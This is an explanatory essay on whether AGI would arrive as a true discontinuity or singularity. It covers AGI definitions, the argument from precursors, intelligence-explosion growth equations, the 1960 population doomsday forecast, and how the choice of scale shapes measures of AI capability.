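# Whether the arrival of AGI is a true discontinuity or singularity, and whether new complex systems ever arise without precursors

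## Two questions about the arrival of AGI, and the argument that joins them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level or above across most cognitive tasks, unlike narrow AI, such as a chess program, which does one thing. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. People who take the idea seriously have long disagreed about how AGI would arrive. Some expect a break with everything before it, in which machines begin to build better machines and progress outruns human understanding. Others reply that nothing complex has ever appeared without a long build-up, and that AGI will be no exception.

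AI in late 2026 is very strong but very uneven. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work. Leading developers now say that a singularity has begun or soon will. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October that "the singularity is here" (speech reprinted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in December that humanity was "on the eve" of it (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

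### Thresholds and scales

One way to define AGI is to set a threshold. Legg set it at a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, while OpenAI's 2018 charter set it at "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that Legg's wording does not specify which tasks count or which people set the standard. Under a strictly economic reading of the charter's definition, the date of AGI could depend on regulation, because a system may be capable of valuable work and still produce no economic value for legal or social reasons.

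Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer a scale of levels, which grades performance separately from generality. An "emerging" system matches or slightly beats an unskilled human. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults with the relevant skill, and an "expert" system reaches at least the 90th. The levels above those are "exceptional" and "superhuman". A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so it can be superhuman at a few tasks and still be emerging overall. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT as emerging because it was competent at short essays and simple code but below that level at most other tasks.

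They also placed other people's definitions on the ladder, at different levels. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the language models of the day already were AGI because they could attempt such a wide range of tasks. Their definition fits the emerging level. Legg's fits the competent level best, and the one in OpenAI's charter fits the exceptional level. Three historians who each used one of these definitions would give three different dates for the arrival of AGI, even if they worked from the same record of the same machines.

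The ladder itself contains a sharp division, since Morris and colleagues classify a system as either narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this division and replace it with five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse those tasks are.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on a percentage scale, where 100% is AGI, defined as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score gives ten points to each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%.

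Hendrycks and colleagues grant that other weightings would be reasonable, and they warn that a system could score 90% while being unable to store new long-term memories. The method of averaging also matters, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models under a family of averages. For example, the geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores (the tenth root of their product) is zero, because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. GPT-4 also scored zero there, so the geometric mean shows no progress over the two years between them. Every weighting and average gives 100% to a system with full marks in everything, but they disagree about how close any other system is to AGI. Somebody also still has to decide whether 95% would count as AGI.

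Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose comparing a system with a sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, across ten cognitive faculties. "Human level" could describe a system that scores above the median on all ten, and so matches at least half the sample on each, or one that scores at the 99th percentile on all ten, and so matches almost everyone in the sample.

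On a graded scale, the date of arrival is partly a convention, because somebody has to choose which level counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the levels approach "does not offer a single threshold". Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point" in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

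The date of AGI's arrival is only partly a matter of convention. Convention determines which point on the curve is called AGI, but not the shape of the curve. If AI went from emerging to superhuman in a week, every definition on the ladder would give the same date to within a week, whereas a climb lasting decades would spread the dates over decades.

Announcements that AGI has arrived so far span at least three years. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made theirs in 2023. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the launch of Astra and then closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society observes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, and Musser quotes researchers who think today's machines still do not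 qualify.

### The two questions

One question is whether the arrival of AGI is a true discontinuity or singularity, with a real break between before and after, or only a faster stretch of the same trend. A discontinuity is, strictly, a jump with no values in between, but people who study technologies use the word for an advance far above the past trend. "Singularity" is a looser word. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described it in 1993 as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", a line that Clark quoted to the economists. Altman had already said in July 2026 that we are "in the singularity", which ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains as the point where AI can improve itself. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) disputes Altman's claim using Vinge's definition.

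The other question is whether new complex systems ever appear without precursors. A precursor is something earlier that a new system is made from or develops from. It can be an ingredient, a part that served another use, or a weaker version of the same thing. This question is mostly about the past, and its cases include exploding stars, the first living cells and human language as well as AI.

Answering one of these questions does not by itself settle the other. People treat them as one because a short argument leads from the history of precursors to a forecast about AGI.

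### The argument from precursors

1. Every major new system had precursors and a gradual build-up.
2. What builds up gradually does not arrive as a discontinuity.
3. AGI is a system of this kind.
4. So AGI will not arrive as a discontinuity.

Step 1 generalises from history, so one clear counterexample would refute it. The conclusion would then lack support, but AGI might still arrive gradually even if something else once did not. Step 2 concerns how a build-up relates to an arrival, so a list of precursors could not establish it, and the whole argument depends on this step. Step 3 requires AGI to have precursors, which it plainly does, since today's models descend from weaker ones. It also requires AGI to resemble the earlier cases in whatever respect made them gradual, which is an induction from old cases to a new one.

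Makrehchi (2025) makes a related argument in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. "History offers no examples of true singularities", Makrehchi writes, only "phase transitions", meaning rapid shifts that societies could still govern. The examples are writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the exchange of species and peoples after 1492, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. This reasoning differs slightly from step 1 because it relies on institutions having eventually absorbed each change, whether or not the change had a long history of precursors.

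Makrehchi does not go as far as step 4 either. Makrehchi expects AI's median effects to be predictable, but thinks AI still carries "singularity-class tail risks", and proposes tests to distinguish continuity from a break. It would count towards continuity if simple scaling models (formulas that predict performance from training resources) kept working, and towards a break if AI systems materially improved their own training without human oversight.

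Some people use the word "singularity" without meaning a sudden jump. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes a 2025 essay in which Altman wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that the exponential progress behind it is "one smooth curve".

### The argument from thresholds

Opponents deny step 2, though they can accept every historical precursor. A slowly changing quantity can reach a threshold at which a system's behaviour changes in kind, and AI that improves AI may be such a threshold.

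The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument in 1965. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

The reasoning does not require a sudden change in chips, data or algorithms, which could accumulate at the same steady rate before and after AI takes over the research. While people do the research, its pace depends on how many researchers there are and how fast they work, and neither changes quickly. Once AI does the research, its pace depends on the quality of the AI, which the research itself improves. Opponents can use this feedback against step 3, since the printing press did not design its successor.

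This threshold need not coincide with AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "Recursive AI" as AI that can carry out the entire cycle of AI research and development without human input, and they say that this and other strategically important kinds of AI could come before or after AGI. Someone could therefore accept that machines will gradually pass human level, with no visible jump, and still expect an explosion a little earlier or later. Morris and colleagues similarly write that progress between their levels of AGI "may be nonlinear", and that the ability to learn new skills may speed up progress to the next level.

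In August 2026 the loop had not closed. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. But AI was already doing part of the work, and Clark reports that Anthropic's researchers now write almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. A defender of step 2 can say that if AI takes over research gradually, there is no sharp line to cross. An opponent can answer that the last part matters most, because a single step that still needs a person may limit the whole loop to human speed.

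### Four meanings of "sudden"

Part of the disagreement is about what "discontinuity" means. Makrehchi lists nuclear weapons among the changes that societies absorbed. The essay *agi (disambiguation)* on jasmi.news instead treats them as a technology that "you either have" or you don't, unlike AGI, which its author expects to arrive "in fits and starts". Their claims about the bomb are compatible, because Makrehchi has in mind the decades after 1945 and the essayist has in mind the moment of acquiring it.

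The failure of an earthen dam helps to separate the meanings. Water rises behind the dam for years, then tops the crest, runs down the outer face and cuts a notch. More water flows through the notch and cuts it deeper, and the dam fails within minutes.

"Sudden" can mean without causes. The failure was not sudden in that sense, because years of rain led up to it and an investigator could trace every stage.

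It can also mean fast. The breach was fast but the filling was slow, so whether the event counts as fast depends on when one starts measuring. Likewise, the build-up of AI has taken seventy years if one starts at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which launched the modern field, and three if one starts at GPT-4.

A third meaning is "unforeseen", which depends on the observer. An engineer who had watched the water gauge might have expected the dam to fail that week, while a family asleep downstream had no idea. A fast event can still be foreseen, as when a demolition crew brings down a dam in seconds on a date everyone knows. Altman's remarks in December were largely about foresight. He said that when models become much smarter than people, it is "hard to have a strong intuition" about what they can do and how quickly.

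Last, a change can be abrupt in its consequences. Even a violent dam breach alters little if the valley below is empty, but it changes life within the hour if there is a town there. Axios argues that an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life, because companies must redesign their workflows and workers must learn when to trust the machines. A gradual change can also have abrupt consequences, as when water behind a dam rises a centimetre a day and does no harm until it reaches the top.

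Clark's claim that the singularity has begun is mainly about pace, since it amounts to a forecast that science as a whole will speed up in the coming years. Makrehchi's historical cases bear on consequences. Precursors bear most directly on causes, because a system that had them did not come from nothing. To reassure anyone, the conclusion that AGI will not arrive as a discontinuity must also cover pace, foresight or consequences, and only step 2 connects these to precursors.

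## Non-linearity, discontinuity and singularity defined

People who argue about AGI often use "non-linear", "discontinuous" and "singular" interchangeably, but the words have different meanings. A relation is non-linear when the effect is not proportional to the cause. A discontinuity, in the strict sense, is a jump. A growing quantity has a singularity when it would pass every finite level before some finite date, so its graph climbs towards a vertical line.

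Three simple examples show how non-linearity, discontinuity and singularity differ. Savings that earn continuously compounded interest grow non-linearly, because twice the wait brings more than twice the gain, but the balance never jumps and is finite on every date. A shop that raises a price from £1 to £2 at midnight creates a discontinuity, because the price jumps, but no singularity, because it stays finite. The hyperbola 1/(1 − t) rises smoothly past every finite number as t approaches 1 from below and has no value at t = 1, so it has a singularity with no jump before it.

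The hyperbola is a problem for the argument from precursors because every level on the curve follows a slightly lower one, yet the curve passes every finite level by a fixed date. If "AGI will not arrive as a discontinuity" means only that capability will pass through the intermediate values, the claim may well be true, but it rules out almost none of the outcomes that worry people.

People who study technologies use the word "discontinuity" more loosely, and measure one in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a technology improves by one unit a year and a single invention then adds thirty, that is a thirty-year discontinuity, even if the inventor built many intermediate prototypes.

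### One equation, several kinds of growth

Economists and AI forecasters often describe feedback with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of something, such as the capability of AI systems, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k scales this rate, and the exponent r determines how strongly the rate depends on the present level. With r = 0, the level does not affect the rate. With r = 1, doubling A doubles the rate, and with r = 2, doubling A quadruples it.

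Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. The equation then gives these results:

| r | A after t years | At 0.9 years | At 1 year | At 5 years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 2t) | 1.67 | 1.73 | 3.32 | none |
| 0 | 1 + t | 1.90 | 2.00 | 6 | none |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.10 | 2.25 | 12.25 | none |
| 1 | e^t | 2.46 | 2.72 | 148 | none |
| 1.1 | 1/(1 − t/10)^10 | 2.57 | 2.87 | 1,024 | at 10 years |
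| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 10 | no finite value | – | at 1 year |

Growth keeps slowing down when r is below 0. When r is between 0 and 1, growth speeds up but stays slower than exponential, and when r is 1, it is exponential. When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and has a singularity.

The exponential grows tenfold every 2.3 years. With r = 2, the first tenfold increase takes 0.9 years, the next takes 0.09, the one after that 0.009, and so on, so infinitely many tenfold increases fit into a single year.

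A short stretch of data may not show whether a curve is heading for a singularity. In the row for r = 1.1, the value after one year is only about 5% above the exponential, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide. Yet the r = 1.1 curve reaches a singularity nine years later, and the exponential never does.

### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

Growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the equation with A^r implies otherwise only because it uses a power of A. Toby Ord, of Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, replaces A^r with an arbitrary function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A), and works out how long the whole rise in A would take.

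If A is rising at the rate f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The total time to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of these small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, the quantity reaches every level before the date t*, and there is a singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The rate f(A) must also stay above zero throughout, or A would stop growing. With f(A) = A² and a start at 1, the integral equals 1, which gives the one-year singularity in the table. With f(A) = A, the integral is a logarithm and grows without limit, so exponential growth never reaches a singularity.

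The case f(A) = A log(A) lies between these. Growth is super-exponential, meaning that A eventually overtakes every exponential, but the integral of 1/f(A) is infinite, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t, a double exponential. Starting from 2, with time in years, A is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four. The number of digits in A grows exponentially.

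Such an equation could describe research. If A is the number of AI researchers at work, and each one's productivity is proportional to log(A) because they learn a little from one another, their combined progress is proportional to A log(A). Ord grants that the zone between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow as long as growth is continuous. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 restores the singularity, and if ideas become harder to find, growth could fall back below the exponential.

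### The time a generation takes

Real feedback takes time, but a differential equation treats every improvement as feeding back at once. Ord notes that if a microphone stands thirty metres from a loudspeaker, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. Similarly, when an AI system helps to build its successor, the improvement feeds back only once the successor is finished.

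If we apply the rule with r = 2 once a year instead of continuously, A increases each year by the square of its current value. The sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1806, and after five years A is 3,263,442. It remains finite at every later date. By the end of the first year, the continuous version has grown past every finite number, while the yearly version has reached 2. The yearly version changes only in jumps, so it is discontinuous but not singular, whereas the continuous version is singular but not discontinuous.

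A stronger rule would not help. Only finitely many yearly steps come before any given date, and each one adds a finite amount. What could help is a shorter step. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time and proves a theorem about it. Growth in steps has a singularity if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times, added together for ever, come to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzle about completing infinitely many stages of a journey.
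- The level of A eventually passes every finite bound as the generations go by. This is the boundlessness condition.

If both conditions hold, infinitely many generations finish by a finite date, and A passes every level before that date. Without the Zeno condition, only finitely many generations fit before any date, and A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many generations if boundlessness fails.

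Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a case of this kind in 1985. In it, digital researchers work on doubling the speed of computers. Each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4 years.

A singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their total is finite. If they run 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total grows without limit, though so slowly that a million generations take only about 14 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec calculated that, for computer speeds, there is no singularity if the machines of generation n are n times as fast as the first ones, but there is one if they are n² times as fast.

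Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, generation n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, but it never reaches a singularity. In the second, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, a barely noticeable difference, and adds only 1/n to A. These generation times add up to about 100.6 years, and by then A has passed every finite level. Whether a singularity occurs therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly the generation times shrink, and hardly at all on how much each generation increases A.

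In this sense, a singularity would require AI developers to shorten their cycle towards zero, which Ord thinks highly unlikely. Some cycles already take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software through which it uses tools, but these change only a small part of what makes a system capable. Training a new model takes months, and designing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades. Solomonoff's story ends differently if the cycle has a minimum length. If no doubling can take less than a month, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1½ months, then one month each. After four years computers are 64 times as fast as at the start, and their speed keeps doubling every month until it reaches some other limit. Growth is super-exponential until the cycle stops shortening, then exponential.

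Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real capability to become infinite, and treats a singularity in a model as a sign that something outside the model must take over before the model reaches it. Still, a sequence that goes from 42 to 1806 in a year would hardly feel gentler than a true hyperbola to someone living through it. Ord adds that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

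The theorem affects what counts as evidence for a singularity. Ord points out that a growth rate that rises steadily, such as 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, gives a curve close to e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is super-exponential but has no singularity. Many people would see a singularity coming if some measure of AI grew this way. Both the blow-up condition and the Zeno condition concern the whole future course of the process, so no finite run of measurements can show that they hold.

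### The population singularity of November 2026

The date of one predicted mathematical singularity has already arrived. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues predicted in *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, says they fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates and found that growth was accelerating. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes their model as dN/dt = aN^(1+k) with k close to 1, which corresponds to the r = 2 row of the table.

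Their fitted curve put the population at very nearly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. Each time the remaining years halved, the population would double. According to Shendruk, the doubling time was about 30 years in 1960, and the formula implied it would shrink to five years by 2016 and six months by late 2025.

The exact day, 13 November, was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper gave an error of five and a half years either way, as Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026). TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) noted that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration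 that a fixed model is hopeless for a system that regulates itself.

Von Foerster's team had a serious mechanism behind the curve, though. They reasoned that people who can communicate also cooperate, so a larger population copes better with its environment and grows faster. The economist Michael Kremer later gave a fuller version in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Any number of people can use the same idea, so a larger population produces more technology for everyone, and better technology supports a larger population. Kremer's model predicts that over most of history the growth rate was proportional to the population, which is again r = 2. As a further test, he compared societies that had no technological contact with one another and found that those with larger initial populations had grown faster.

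When the date came there were about 8.3 billion people. The growth rate for the year was 0.83% (Statistics Times, *World population*, 2026). The rate had peaked at just over 2% in 1963, only three years after the forecast (Ortiz-Ospina, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, 2026). According to the mathematician Sarah Hart in *News just in* (2026), the population took 121 years to grow from one billion to two, 48 years from two to four, and another 48 from four to eight. On a hyperbola with r = 2, that last doubling should have taken about half as long as the one before. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (Scoop, *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century*, 2024).

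The population totals kept matching the forecast long after the feedback had weakened. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), which covers a new retrospective in *Science*, says the link between population size and growth rate weakened in the mid-1960s. Yet it describes the fit as close until the late 1970s, and Shendruk extends the period of close fit to the 1990s. In 1987 *Science* published a follow-up called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", according to a list kept by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby. The title was accurate. The formula gives 3.6 billion for 1975, when there were about 4 billion people, so the slowdown at first brought the population back towards the curve. By 2020 the formula gives 27 billion, more than three times the real number. The growth rate was therefore a better guide than the total to whether the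 singularity was still on course.

A physics blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, attributes the failure to the absence of any term for finite resources. Cohen gave Gibbs a different explanation, that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Cohen's explanation fits the record better. Hart notes that food production more than kept pace with population, while the average number of children per woman fell from five to 2.2. More people went on producing more technology, but better technology stopped leading to larger families. Falling birth rates would not limit a population of AI systems, since a company can run more copies whenever it has the chips, but other limits could apply.

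The date was also less certain than the stated error suggests. According to the same blog post, a doomsday around 2100 also fits the old data reasonably well with a slightly different exponent. The history may not have been hyperbolic at all. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the wider claim that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the start of farming until the 20th century. A test for that pattern can mislead, because invented data with no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards would also show faster growth at larger sizes, even though the growth rate changed only once and the curve is not a hyperbola. The early population figures are rough estimates, and TechSpot reports that adding United Nations figures up to 2023 weakens Kremer's relation.

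None of this shows that the slowdown is permanent. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* notes that each earlier slowdown ended in a burst of innovation, but that nobody can be sure this one will.

### Older and looser meanings of "singularity"

Most people who speak of "the singularity" use the term in a non-mathematical sense. In an 1873 essay on science and free will, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described singular points as conditions in which a very small cause has a very large effect. A loose rock balanced on a mountainside is at such a point, and so is a tense country in which one word can start a war. Maxwell was interested in prediction. Even if the same causes always have the same effects, no set of causes recurs exactly, and at a singular point a tiny difference is enough to change the outcome.

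For AGI to be singular in Maxwell's sense, AI research would have to reach an unstable state in which one modest addition, such as a new training method or a decision to let machines run the experiments, changed the whole course of events. Reaching that state would require long preparation, just as a rock has to be up the mountain before a touch can send it down, but it would not require infinite growth or superhuman machines. In this sense of singularity, precursors help explain the sudden change, so pointing them out is not an argument against it.

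The historian Henry Adams came closer to the modern idea. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how Adams started from the rate at which coal output doubled, proposed a general law of acceleration in 1904, and later extended it to thought itself. Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A constant doubling time gives only exponential growth, so the doubling time would have to keep shrinking for this to happen.

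The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which von Neumann said that accelerating technology seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Von Neumann gave no equation or date. His claim was about consequences, so AGI would satisfy it by ending enough of the present order, for instance by making human work or government unnecessary, even if this took fifty years.

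Vernor Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which people cannot foresee what will happen. He first published the idea in 1983, comparing the change to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, and wrote the better-known line about discarding our models in 1993. He argued that people cannot work out what something much cleverer than they are will think of, just as a novelist cannot write a convincing character with a superhuman mind. AGI at roughly human level might not be enough to make the future unpredictable in this way. The machines would have to surpass the people making the forecasts, but they could do so slowly and along a smooth curve. Vinge's conclusion is also stronger than his argument supports, since a chess beginner who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict who will win.

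Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularize the singularity, expects the least abrupt version of it. In his account, Fisher and Severini explain, each technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially and then levelling off, but a successor with a steeper curve takes over before progress stalls. Together, these successive curves produce steady exponential growth. Kurzweil places the singularity, which he describes as a merging of human and machine intelligence, in the mid-2040s. Ord reports that elsewhere Kurzweil saw double-exponential growth in the long-run data and preferred an equation with A log(A) because its curve never becomes vertical. Kurzweil found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world".

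Kurzweil's singularity requires AGI to continue a trend that began long before it, with new technologies arriving in time to replace exhausted ones. It doesn't require a jump, a finite date at which growth becomes infinite, or a break with what came before. It could therefore happen exactly as Kurzweil describes even if the conclusion of the argument from precursors is true.

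## When a jump depends on the scale of measurement

Population can be plotted as a count of people, but AI capability has no equally obvious measure. Whether AI capability has jumped can therefore depend on the scale used to measure it.

### Order, intervals and ratios

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The places in a race show who finished ahead of whom, but second place may be a tenth of a second or half an hour behind first. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so a rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the Celsius zero is only a convention. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense on it.

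Saying that one AI model is better than another requires only an ordinal scale. Calling an advance a leap compares the size of one gap with others, and calling progress an acceleration compares the gains of successive periods, so both require at least an interval scale. Saying that one model is "twice as capable" as another requires a ratio scale.

Suppose four models, released a year apart, score 1, 2, 4 and 8. Progress seems to be accelerating, with gains of 1, 2 and 4. The base-2 logarithms of the scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is steady progress, and the square roots of those logarithms are 0, 1, 1.41 and 1.73, which is a slowdown. All three scales rank the models in the same order, so if the evidence supports only the ranking, it can't show whether progress is accelerating, steady or slowing.

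A strict jump, which skips a range of values, remains a jump however smoothly the axis is stretched. But developers release models one at a time, so every record of AI progress consists of such jumps, and people argue about their size. Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress only partly helps, because the result depends on how the earlier trend is extended. If four models released a year apart score 1, 2, 4 and 8, and a fifth scores 64 a year later, the fifth is 2 years ahead of a trend that doubles annually but 13 years ahead of a straight line that continues the last gain of 4 a year.

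### Two pictures of the same models

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability. The argument starts from two popular graphs of the best models' scores. The scores rise in a nearly straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, and curve steeply upward on the time horizon measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Lewis holds that these are essentially the same graph with a transformed axis.

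The index combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. No single benchmark can cover the whole history, because weak models score near zero on hard ones and strong models score near 100% on easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore fitted one equation to all the scores together:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates slightly weaker models from slightly stronger ones. The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fitting program searches for the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of one benchmark,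 which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the published index instead assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

METR measures the length of a task by how long people need for it, not by how long the AI runs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. One of the longer ones, rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs much faster, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and each task's length is the geometric mean of its successful times. For each AI model, the team fitted a logistic curve to its chance of success against the logarithm of task length. The length at which that curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.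 In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer.

Ho and colleagues found that the capability score predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Their conversion formula gives a horizon of e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes, so every gain of about 0.19 in C doubles the horizon. Applied to four of their models, it gives these figures:

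| Model | C | Gain in C | Implied horizon | Gain in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | – | 4 min | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 0.37 | 15 min | 11 min |
| o3-mini (high setting) | 2.29 | 0.32 | 48 min | 33 min |
| GPT-5 (high setting) | 2.65 | 0.36 | 181 min | 133 min |

The gains in C are roughly equal, while each gain in minutes is three or four times the one before.

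### Which scale is right?

Treating capability as proportional to the horizon in minutes gives odd results. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719, so this single product update would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The example is slightly unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above trend, and when the horizon is measured at an 80% success rate, the step is only 40% as large as everything before it. But in any period slightly longer than its doubling time, a steady exponential gains more than in all its earlier history.

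Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from people, because the time someone needs for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder relative to that person's ability. A doctoral student in mathematics might answer an exam question in an hour that would take an outsider weeks with the textbooks. Kwa and colleagues saw a milder case with METR's own software, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same issues. On this view, the logarithm of the horizon is closer to a measure of ability than the horizon itself. Lewis also gives the opposing view that time may be the right measure, since employers pay for it, and that our intuitions may compress differences in ability much as our ears compress loudness.

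Equal steps on a logarithmic scale do not always represent equal increases in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

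Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a ten-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. Lewis replies that the equal steps come from assuming a logistic curve. With the curve's slope parameter α set to 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. A straight line with flat ends fits the benchmark data about as well and would space the models slightly differently. Lewis concedes that this matters little for the broad picture, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. But that correlation is not reassuring, because a ranking is a poor measure of speed. A company could create a burst of "progress" in a ranking by releasing one large improvement as a hundred small ones.

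The tests also change along with the models. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and Kwa and colleagues noticed a possible speed-up in the same year. Lewis proposes that a similar flaw in the tests produced both results. Many of the benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which that year's new "reasoning" models were especially good, and these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's suite has a similar break, where tasks lasting seconds give way to longer ones. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, and a real acceleration fits the same data. But Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations also found one in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

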